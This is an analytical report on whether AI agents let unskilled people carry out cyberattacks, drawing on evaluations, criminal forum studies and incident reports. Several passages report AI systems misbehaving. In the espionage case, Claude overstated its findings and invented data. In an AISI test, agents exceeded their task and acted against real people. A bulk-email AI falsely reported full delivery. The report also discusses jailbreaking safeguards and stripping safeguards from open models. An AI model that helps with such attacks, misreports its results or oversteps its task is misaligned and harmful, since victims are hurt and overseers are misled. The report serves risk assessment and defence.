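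In other respects, the test may understate what the models can do. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve it. The agents also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. Earlier AISI tests had allowed it, but *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that in a small number of runs the agents went beyond their task and used it to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk security tests after reporting the incident in August, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter controls.

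No beginner took part in the Zero Energy test, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But people contributed so little that it is hard to see where a lack of skill would have caused a failure. The main exception is setting the objective. AISI asked for administrative control of a specific part of the network, with a precise way to confirm success. Someone who knows little about networks might ask for something vaguer and be unable to tell whether the agent had achieved it.

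### When the instructions are less specific

In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz Research and Irregular gave earlier agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten challenges based on the kinds of serious weaknesses found in real companies. The agents were generally very good when they had a specific task, but did worse in a more realistic setting with less direction.

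An agent given a broad target first has to decide where to look, and it can get stuck on a bad choice, as happened to the agent that Yu and colleagues ran on its own. Experts know which systems tend to be weak and can narrow the search, which beginners mostly can't do, so skill still helps when an agent needs a specific target.

All three models in the Wiz and Irregular test date from 2025, and the results from Zero Energy suggest that the best agents now need much less direction. Those agents had to find the route themselves, but they were still told which network to attack and what to obtain. Neither test covered choosing a victim worth attacking or turning access into money.

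The software around a model, often called a harness, can also make up for a lack of direction. It gives the model tools, tracks what the model has learned and determines when the model should continue. The American consultancy Booz Allen tested whether 18 models could break into a live network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished, but that a cheap harness then closed the gap between it and other models.

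Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation greatly understates the risk. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the threat appearing large, because it sells security services to the American government, and the document urges the United States to speed up its work on AI attack and defence. The finding is still plausible, because Tang and colleagues also found a large difference between agents running the same model. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's bug-fixing study, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent, but attacks may differ because they last longer and give an agent more to keep track of.

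Building a good harness takes skill, but an unskilled attacker may be able to use one that someone else built. They are then much like a script kiddie who bought a kit, except that the harness can adapt to the target.

### Defenders remain largely untested

None of these results shows how an agent would do against people who notice an attack and respond. RAND's challenges and The Last Ones were passive. Zero Energy improved on AISI's earlier ranges by having automatic protection on its computers, but no human or AI security team watched for intruders or acted against them. AISI says the test therefore provides no evidence about whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

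Irregular's scores are indirect evidence about detection, and they suggest that agents have been improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. If an attack had to escape notice at three separate points, with an independent 52% chance at each, it would do so 14% of the time. This is only an illustration, since an average of 52% may mean that a model always evades some kinds of detection and never evades others.

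Defenders could become more important as agents improve. GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked on Zero Energy for more than 15 hours, which would give a security team a long time to notice the attack. A beginner watching the agent would probably not know which actions were likely to attract attention, while an expert might tell it to slow down or avoid a closely watched computer.

Defenders also have AI. TechInformed reports that AI systems in an August 2025 competition held by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, found 54 of the 63 weaknesses that organisers had planted in software and repaired 43. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests of attack alone leave out this benefit to defenders. They call for tests with active defenders, but these would cost more to build, and the results would depend on how good the defenders are.

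Many possible victims have nobody watching their systems for attacks, though. A small business with old software and no security staff is more like the passive targets in these tests than a bank is.

### Which models unskilled attackers can get

AISI tested the Astra models with their security safeguards off, so the results on Zero Energy do not describe what the public can do with the released versions. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. According to Thesis9, OpenAI intends the less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra only for a smaller group of approved security users. These refusals and access limits may stop many beginners, but they are separate from any limit caused by the model's unreliability.

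Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre links attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Once its developer has released it, nobody can monitor every user, ban criminals or withdraw the model, and people with the technical knowledge can remove its safeguards.

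Open models are only slightly weaker than the best closed ones. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On AISI's short security tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models Claude Code had used to solve the RAND challenges. So by the time RAND published its retest, an open model had roughly the skills needed for those challenges, although nobody has reported trying it on them.

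On a long attack, the open models were further behind. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. On average it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the security skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan. If it couldn't sustain the plan, unreliability was still holding back the models that unskilled attackers could most easily get in the summer of 2026, though it mattered less for the best models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2, finishing below Sonnet 4.5.

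Lower prices partly compensate for lower ability. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Claude model. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could aim the DeepSeek model at 71 targets. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 51%. Cheap, unreliable models are therefore a greater danger to the public as a whole than to any particular victim.

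Restricting the best models delays wider access, but perhaps only by months. If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, they would have matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026, and would match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions against assuming this, because its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump of April 2026. It describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, for example by using the strongest closed models to find and repair their own weaknesses.

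## What criminals say about AI tools on their own forums

The tests by RAND and AISI show what an agent can do for someone who operates it well, but not whether criminals have gained anything from AI. Some of the best evidence of whether they have comes from online forums where people interested in cybercrime trade tools, ask for help and show off. Posts up to July 2026 suggest AI mainly helped people who could already program. Beginners often complained that it didn't work for them, and they could buy ready-made kits instead.

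### What beginners could already buy

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how cybercrime became an industry. Sellers first offered tools that customers found hard to use, and a second market developed to help those customers. Sellers then found it more profitable to combine the tool and the help into a service. For example, a customer can pay a "booter" service to knock a website offline without running an attack program.

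Moneva, Ruiter and Meinsma's *Criminal expertise and hacking efficiency* (2024) says that cheap kits come with tutorials and that much of this material is free on the ordinary web. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2024* (2024) says that a cybercriminal does not need to be "tech savvy".

AI's uplift should be measured against these products. If a beginner would succeed 30% of the time with a rented service and 40% of the time with AI, the uplift is only 10 percentage points. A service is also more reliable, because the seller has usually found the worst bugs and may fix new ones. This means the customer's ability to fix bugs hardly matters.

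However, a kit works only in the situations its maker planned for. Free kits are also often outdated, because developers tend to give scripts away once the scripts have lost much of their effectiveness, as Hughes and colleagues note. AI should therefore help attackers most when no kit fits the target.

Skill made a difference before AI could help. In September 2021, Moneva and colleagues gave 69 students of computer security and software engineering an hour to deface a deliberately vulnerable website, while software recorded their keystrokes and clicks. The researchers divided the attack into seven phases and counted an attempt as more efficient if the student moved forward without repeating phases or going back. Students with more expertise tended to be more efficient, as criminologists had found with burglars.

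But a beginner who keeps retracing their steps may still get in if nobody is watching. An AI agent can also do the retracing for them, so their inefficiency probably matters less than it did in 2021.

### Reading the forums

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept the 97,895 discussion threads that began between 1 November 2022 (OpenAI released ChatGPT that month) and 10 December 2025.

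They read 3,203 of these discussions by hand. They chose 300 at random across dates and forums, and another 300 at random across topics that software had identified. An AI model selected the other 2,603 as being about vibe coding or its effects. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The AI model was poor at selecting and labelling threads. About a fifth of the threads it picked were irrelevant. It also labelled 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. This would have been a direct count of uplift, but the model's detailed labels were nearly always wrong, so the researchers discarded them. Its selection also made vibe coding look much more common than it was. In the random samples, other uses were far more widespread.

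### Why beginners got little from AI

Most of the success stories were about ordinary programming. One forum user spent an hour trying ten scripts for listing emails, but none quite worked until ChatGPT wrote one that did on the first try. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new security weakness. People still relied mainly on ready-made scripts for attack software.

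Forum users often said that AI helps only those who can check its work. One warned that without some programming knowledge "you won't know what part of the code broke" and will struggle even to ask the AI for a fix. (Hughes and colleagues altered the wording of posts to protect their writers.) The introductory students on Replit had the same difficulty. Other forum users hesitated to use AI-written attack code before testing it at length, or expected it to become impossible to maintain.

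Chatbots advertised as built for crime did no better. Users asked for free access to them and speculated about what they might do, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used them to learn or to make working tools. The people behind one well-known product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Discussion of criminal chatbots fell from early 2024, and the general excitement of 2023 gave way to more scepticism. Posts about using AI to mass-produce web articles also declined, but Hughes and colleagues suggest this was because the method worked and people no longer needed advice. The decline in talk about criminal chatbots looks more like disappointment, because so many users had complained about them.

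Refusals account for some of the disappointment. After late 2024, ways around the safeguards on mainstream models usually stopped working within a week, so many users turned to open models they could run themselves, which were slower and made more mistakes. The loss of reliability from switching has probably shrunk since, because by mid-2026 the best open models were only months behind the closed ones.

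AI made the most difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. These schemes earn little from each page or victim, so they depend on volume, and one bad page among thousands barely reduces their income. Even so, users described doing a lot of manual work to edit the output and keep platforms from detecting it.

### Two scenarios, and the first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two imagined futures. In the more extreme one, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after a Japanese science fiction series, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal business, so one person could buy a "crime gang in a box" and leave it running. In the milder one, "vibercrime", people adopt AI piecemeal. Skilled criminals work somewhat faster, and more beginners join with fragile software they don't understand, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

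Unreliability would have different effects in these two futures. A crime gang in a box would require agents that can recover from most of their own errors. In the vibercrime scenario, beginners can start projects but have trouble keeping them working.

Hughes and colleagues saw traces of both scenarios up to the end of 2025, but no major disruption. The earlier version of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which passed peer review for a workshop in June 2026, concluded that even complaints about "vibercriminals" might exaggerate what had changed. The University of Edinburgh's press release about the work, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, gave industry the message "don't panic yet".

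In August 2026, the researchers extended the data to 10 July, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added almost 80% as many threads as the previous three years. Interest probably rose sharply, though changes in data collection could explain some of the increase.

From January, many forum users adopted Claude for vibe coding. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, such as websites, rather than attack programs. Beginners complained a lot, and Hughes and colleagues concluded that only people with existing skills were using it effectively. Users also complained more often than before that AI-built projects had become hard to maintain.

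Another frequent complaint in 2026 came from people who had finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it. This suggests that, for some people, the main obstacle was no longer getting the software to work. It isn't clear how skilled they were, so the complaints don't show that beginners had overcome the problem of unreliable code.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for earlier years. Hughes and colleagues read 575 threads for the update, but an AI model had selected 548 of them. They had themselves found that this kind of selection gives a misleading picture unless there is a large random sample as well.

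### A second look, at more exclusive forums

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, which probably have many beginners. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) also covers forums that admit only people whom members have invited or vetted. A security company's AI search tool returned 12,707 threads, which the researchers narrowed to 163 by reading summaries. Those threads came from 21 forums, were posted between January and July 2025, and contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors.

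Researchers rated about 40% of the threads as showing no technical knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use, and 32% as showing real mastery of AI. Concerns about AI made up 17.6% of the material they categorized, and half of those were doubts about whether it was useful. One poster accepted that AI had made simple scripts easier to write but complained that it "gave the false impression to beginners that they can write whatever they want". Others said that AI code was full of mistakes, or that the AI lost track of what they were trying to build.

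Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at an experimental stage, with scams looking more promising than attack software. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont expects scammers to benefit first because the profits are easier to reach and individuals have less AI protecting them than organisations do.

The two studies agree, although they used different forums and methods. The scepticism also goes back further. *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reports that Sophos found many doubters on criminal forums in November 2023 and again a year later. Sophos sells security products, so it has little reason to play down the threat.

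### Who is missing from the forums

Getting stuck gives beginners a reason to ask for help on a forum, so those whose AI agent solves the problem may never visit one. As agents improve, the people who gain most from them could stop appearing in forum posts, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may be succeeding quietly, but argue that real gains would have produced guides and products for sale on the forums. Many forum users also value the company of other hackers, so they might keep posting even if they no longer needed help. The argument works well for attack kits, which people have to get from other criminals, but less well for agents, which anyone can get from an ordinary company. When forum users asked for bots that could move around websites like a person, others generally told them to use mainstream agents. Criminals who succeed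 with agents may need to buy nothing on the forums except a Claude account, although many of the accounts offered in 2026 were scams.

Posters may also have reasons to mislead. Skilled members gain status and income from the belief that skill is essential. The poster who complained about beginners' false impressions admitted elsewhere in the same discussion that they were probably trying to protect their job. Dupont and colleagues add that some contributors are police or security analysts in disguise, and that criminals may keep their most valuable methods to themselves. Sellers have the opposite motive and exaggerate what their AI products can do.

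The most serious limitation is timing. Dupont's data end in July 2025, and Hughes and colleagues' main data end before the release of the agents that solved the RAND challenges. Even the update stops in July 2026, and no published forum research seems to cover the months since then. The posts are good evidence that chat assistants and early coding agents disappointed unskilled criminals, but much weaker evidence about the agents available now.

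### Limits that better AI may not remove

Breaking into a computer is only part of a profitable crime. Hughes and colleagues treat criminal groups as small start-ups, using a model by the security researcher Ross Anderson and others. In this model, technical skill is one barrier to entry. A criminal who gets past it still has to grow the business, deal with bottlenecks and defenders, and compete with other criminals doing the same thing. Hughes and colleagues argue that organisation and logistics matter more to most cybercrime businesses than programming. One of the hardest parts is "cashing out", which means turning stolen data or access into money the criminal can spend.

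Attackers also have to avoid arrest, and using AI can make that harder. Experienced posters in the study by Dupont and colleagues assumed that AI companies watch conversations and help the police. One advised treating every new chat as though "you have been summoned to the police station". A beginner may not know which details would identify them. Running an open model on the attacker's own computer avoids monitoring by AI companies but doesn't remove the traces left on the victim's system or in the payments.

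Criminals also need partners they can trust, since different groups specialise in gaining access, renting out infected computers and other parts of the work. A beginner has no reputation and can't easily tell a real service from a fraud. One poster warned that an AI calling tool for scammers might secretly send everything it stole to its maker. A capable agent could replace some of these partners, but someone would still have to handle the money.

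AI may weaken some of these limits too. Posters discussed agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims, and by 2026 some were using agents for routine administration. But Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion before 2026 of using agents to run the logistics of cybercrime, including cashing out.

How much protection these limits give depends on how they work. Suppose AI raises the number of beginners who can break into a company from 10 in a thousand to 80, and one in ten of those who get in gets paid. The difficulty of getting paid keeps the number of successful thefts low, but AI still raises it from one to eight. If instead the available money launderers can handle only three thefts, the total can't rise above three, however good the AI becomes. Competition for victims can have a similar effect, and romance scammers on the forums were already complaining that victims had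 become scarcer and more suspicious.

None of this protects much against attackers who don't want money. Moneva and colleagues note that script kiddies often deface websites to gain status among other hackers, while others do it for political reasons. These attackers don't need a buyer or a money launderer, and the victim still has to repair the damage.

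## Reported attacks by unskilled people using AI

Besides discussing AI on forums, some criminals have left evidence of how they used it in attacks. AI companies can examine their users' conversations, and careless attackers have left logs, notes and code where others could read them. Investigators have used this material to describe several attacks since 2025 by people who seem to have had little skill. In the earliest, the attacker sold programs that an AI had written. By 2026, AI agents were breaking into companies for people who gave them only vague instructions.

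### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a person in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware to sell to other criminals. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, with packages priced from $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged the programs capable, with features for avoiding security software.

Anthropic inferred from the seller's use of Claude that they lacked skill, because they seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without it. But relying on AI for everything doesn't prove that someone couldn't have managed without it. The same document describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows internals well and still relied heavily on Claude to write attack software.

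The seller made the ransomware despite lacking skill, and added features by continuing to prompt. Anthropic eventually banned the account, but it names no buyers or victims, so it is unclear how well the ransomware worked on real systems. A seller who can't test the code properly might not discover a fault in the decryption until victims have paid and still can't unlock their files, which would give later victims less reason to pay.

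A better-known case in the same document is better evidence about agents than about beginners. An extortionist used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, demanding between $75,000 and more than $500,000. The agent helped break into networks, decided which data to steal and wrote the ransom notes. When its first attempts to avoid security software failed, it came up with others, so it did some of the recovery itself. But the extortionist had given it detailed written instructions about preferred methods, which suggests some existing knowledge. Anthropic does not call the extortionist unskilled.

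### Skilled attackers had to check the AI's claims

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a much more professional operation, which its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

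Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. These errors did not stop the campaign, but Anthropic considered them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not say how many of the unsuccessful attempts failed because of them.

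The checking took the operators little time. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The skill needed for that review depends on the claim. Anyone can test a password by trying it, but telling whether a supposed weakness is real or a document is valuable takes some knowledge. Even the trained testers studied by Yu and colleagues passed along many false findings from their agent.

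### More than 600 firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, traces an AI-assisted hacking campaign to a Russian-speaking individual or small group. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attackers gained access to more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attackers got in through login pages that owners had left open to the internet, protected only by a weak password, and found no new weakness in the firewalls.

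AI wrote most of the attackers' software and planned their attacks. In several organisations, the attackers got past the firewall and copied the complete database of users' login details. They also targeted backups, which criminals often do before using ransomware, although AWS does not report that they used any.

AWS could judge the attackers' skill unusually well because they had left plans, notes, code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. It rated their ability as low to medium. They were not complete beginners, since they could run standard attack programs and automate routine work. But they could not debug a failed attempt or think of another approach when the usual ones did not work. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attackers ran into trouble when a target differed from the plan. In the recovery formula, p was fairly high on simple targets, but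 r was low.

The attackers largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward methods. They wrote in their notes that the owner had already repaired the weakness, the necessary connection was closed, or the weakness did not exist in that version of the system. Most of these obstacles came from the target and would also have stopped an expert's first attempt, though an expert would have been better at finding a second route. The case is therefore good evidence that ordinary defences protect against attackers of this kind, but weaker evidence that the AI's mistakes do.

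Individual failures also did not stop the campaign, which continued for at least five weeks. When the attackers met a well-protected network, they moved on to an easier one. Good defences kept an organisation fairly safe from them but did not protect other organisations.

### A beginner's agent breaches 14 companies

In June 2026, the security research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an analysis of an attacker's files. The attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was using it to attack others. The owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning up the server. The files included more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and evidence that the attacker had breached at least 14 companies.

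The agent did nearly all the technical work. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often gave only a vague instruction, and Claude found the target's exposed systems, wrote the attack code, checked that it had gained access and collected the data. This attacker left the planning and adapting to the agent, unlike the AWS attackers, who got stuck when their plans did not fit the target.

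The two cases overlapped in time, and the attackers may have chosen very different targets, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that agents had removed the limit AWS found. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS describes as at least a generation behind the leading models.

OALABS inferred the attacker's inexperience partly from the vague instructions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 20 trained testers who had an agent in the experiment by Yu and colleagues also began by handing it the whole task. The attacker's mistakes are more persuasive evidence. The attacker asked Claude to edit a CV containing their full name, location and education, and later confirmed their home internet address while investigating a possible break-in on one of their own machines. They also ran the agents on somebody else's server, which is how the owner got the files.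 These mistakes show a lack of care about getting caught, which often goes with inexperience, but a careless attacker may still be able to program.

AI failures don't seem to have stopped the attacker from breaching these companies. The published accounts don't include how many other companies the agent attacked unsuccessfully, so its reliability can't be determined from them. Profiting from the breaches seems to have been harder than carrying them out. Claude estimated what the stolen data might be worth and eventually suggested ways to profit from it, but nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made any money.

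### What other attackers' logs contain

In August 2026, Talos, the security research group at the technology company Cisco, published an analysis of AI logs and related files from many attackers. It found that beginners could make malicious programs that technically worked, but the programs did little, and the beginners could hardly update or improve them. Skilled users got far more out of the same kind of AI. Some had built systems that could carry out an attack from the first search to lasting access without human help.

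Cisco Talos describes a case that resembles the experience of the vibe coders. A person with little understanding of programming had an AI write software for knocking websites offline using a network of hijacked televisions. The AI delivered a working version, but the person then complained that devices were not connecting properly and that the program was too large. An attack also required hijacked televisions, and the person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. Cisco Talos does not report a successful attack with the software.

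Another case shows how knowledge of a subject can partly replace the ability to program. An experienced sender of bulk email had an AI build and run a system to find which of tens of millions of old addresses still worked. The AI spent a substantial share of its time fixing problems its own changes had caused. Throughout the recorded period, the messages failed a standard check that receiving services use to verify the sender, and Gmail began limiting how many it accepted.

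The operator showed little interest in reading the code but knew what the results should look like. When the system reported that it had sent 2,050 messages and delivered all of them, the operator found this implausible and told the AI to investigate. Someone new to bulk email might have believed the result. An attacker who has spent years running purchased kits may similarly be able to spot an AI's silent failures without knowing how to code.

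Cisco Talos also found a French-speaking operator who used AI to turn published research on a known weakness into a system for collecting passwords and other secrets. Talos rated this person a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more capable operator. The software contained duplicated code, unreliable checks and features that did not work as described. One list of targets contained 9,180 addresses, and the collected files seem to have come from 54 targets. If those 54 were all on the list, the success rate was about 0.6%. Many of the other addresses probably never had the weakness, so flaws in the software may not explain most of the misses.

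In another case, a Brazilian operator repeatedly had to ask how to run code that the AI had written. Cisco Talos rated the operator as a junior-to-intermediate security tester but a weaker developer. In one session, the AI tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without finding one that worked. The AI was reliable in the narrow sense that it kept the attempt running and fixed a memory problem along the way, but the approach failed. It is uncertain whether the operator was a criminal, because some of the work looked like legitimate testing for clients.

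Finding AI on an attacker's computer does not prove that it contributed to the attack. A Turkish-speaking operator mined cryptocurrency on up to 582 hijacked machines and used AI throughout the server that managed them. But the recovered conversations did not link the AI to creating or spreading the mining software. Counting this as an AI-enabled attack could overstate how much AI helped the operator.

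### One success for every twelve targets

The cases so far mostly leave out failed attacks. Research published in autumn 2026 by NorForge, a consultancy that works on containing AI agents, is a rare exception. NorForge examined how criminals used a free agent system that is given a goal and tries to find its own way to achieve it. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) reports that the criminals had left their copies of the system open to the internet, so NorForge could read both their instructions and the results.

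Some of the goals were only a few words long and amounted to asking for credit card numbers or cryptocurrency. The agents found both. They mostly exploited basic mistakes by website owners, such as private functions that did not require a login.

About 90% of the attacks failed. They cost an average of $4.17 per target and about $50 per successful break-in, which implies about one success for every 12 targets.

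Unreliability mainly cost these attackers money. Sanabria describes the method as inefficient and relatively expensive, because users who didn't know how to hack had the agent work everything out from scratch. An expert could presumably have saved money by ruling out hopeless targets and approaches. But $50 is not much to pay for access to a company's systems if the attacker doesn't care which company it is.

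The 90% figure includes failures that may have had different causes. Some may have been due to unreliability, because the agent misunderstood the target, gave up too early or repeated a mistake. In other cases, the target may have had no weakness that anyone could have found in the time. To separate these causes, someone would have to give the same targets to a skilled tester and count how many the tester could break into. If the tester could break into half of them, the agents missed most of the opportunities, and more reliable agents could multiply the number of victims. If the tester could break into only one in ten, the agents were already doing about as well as a skilled tester.

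### Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues looked for patterns across the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, rather than describing a few people in detail as case reports do. They matched each user's requests to Claude with techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' behaviour. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering every stage of an attack.

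They concluded that working across the whole attack chain no longer distinguishes the most skilled attackers. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, which they think might have indicated a well-resourced group five years earlier. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in September 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

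This makes the number of techniques a poor measure of skill, but it doesn't show that beginners complete attacks, since a person can ask for help with every stage and fail at the second. Most users still wanted help with preparation. Claude developed attack software or similar resources for 69% of them, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts.

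Use of AI inside victims' networks seemed to be growing. Between the first and second halves of the year, observations of users searching for accounts on a system they had entered rose by 8.9% and observations of automated data theft by 6.2%, while development of attack software fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues report that people with low and medium skill were among those increasingly using Claude in live operations. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores.

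Skill and risk were only weakly correlated, at 0.28, after skill was removed from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself. Differences in skill would account for only about 8% of the variation in risk. But Claude graded the users' skill from their instructions and their use of software, and errors in those grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is. An expert who gives an agent lazy instructions may look like a beginner, as in the OALABS case.

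Guru and colleagues expect attackers to come to differ mainly in the quality of the harness they build around a model. The criminals in NorForge's research built theirs from a free agent system and existing tools made for capture-the-flag competitions.

### More unskilled attackers or busier skilled ones?

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The Centre said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

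According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At the October rate, the month's total would have been about 1,600, at least eight times the spring level. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the figure covers all unauthorised access, with or without AI.

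Neither figure shows whether the attackers were beginners or experts. A thousand beginners who each break into one company produce the same number of reports as ten experts who each break into a hundred. Both groups would also probably use known attack methods, since beginners depend on AI for existing methods and experts have little reason to invent new ones while the old ones work. A single weakness in popular software could also cause a jump in reports without any change in who is attacking.

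Some investigations support the second explanation. Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded an intrusion in May 2026 in which an AI-driven attack copied an entire internal database in under two minutes. Its director of threat research, Michael Clark, concluded that AI was replacing attackers' scripts, not the attackers themselves. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent searched for targets and started attacks without human help, but the successes Unit 42 could confirm came from the attacker's manual work. AI widened the search in that case, but the successful attacks still seem to have depended on the attacker's skill.

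The firewall campaign shows that the two explanations can both be true. One low-skilled attacker or small group compromised more than 600 devices, which could look in national statistics like a crime wave involving many people. AI may therefore have made some unskilled attackers very active without greatly increasing their number.

To tell these possibilities apart, investigators would need to link incidents to individual attackers. An influx of beginners should produce many attackers with few victims each, and many first-time offenders among those arrested. If established criminals had become more productive, the number of attackers would stay about the same and each would have more victims. The published autumn figures do not include this information.

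### Which attacks become public

Investigators have learned about these attackers mostly through the attackers' own mistakes. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the material Cisco Talos analysed had been exposed online by accident. The AWS attackers left their files on an open server, the OALABS attacker kept them on a victim's machine, and NorForge's criminals forgot to protect their agents. Attackers who secure their systems rarely appear in such research, so it probably overstates the share of criminals using AI who are careless or unskilled.

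Another bias makes AI look more successful than it is, because successful attacks attract more attention than failed ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the report states that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. But the American broadcaster WDBO quotes Anthropic's warning that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel the company has found. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques, which may have excluded many people who asked a few questions and gave up.

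The organisations that publish these cases also have an interest in how the public sees them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models "out of existence". Other critics complained that Anthropic's account of the Chinese operation emphasised what Claude could do but gave defenders little they could use. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. These interests may affect which cases the organisations publish and how they describe them, but they don't make the evidence false. Anthropic also reported that Claude had invented results, which made its product look less capable, and Amazon stressed that basic precautions would have defeated the attackers it described.

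A single well-documented case is enough to show that unskilled people can break into companies with AI. The OALABS logs come close to being such a case, if the attacker was as inexperienced as the researchers believe. But the 14 breached companies could be the result of 20 attempts or 2,000. If it was 20, an average company would have good reason to fear a beginner with an AI agent, whereas if it was 2,000, the danger would mostly be to companies with unusually poor security.

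AI companies are best placed to supply the missing number because their records include people who failed and gave up. They could randomly sample accounts that tried to attack a real target and publish how many succeeded, how many stopped after an AI error, and how many were stopped by the target's defences. The sample would still miss people who run open models on their own computers, because no company can see their failures.
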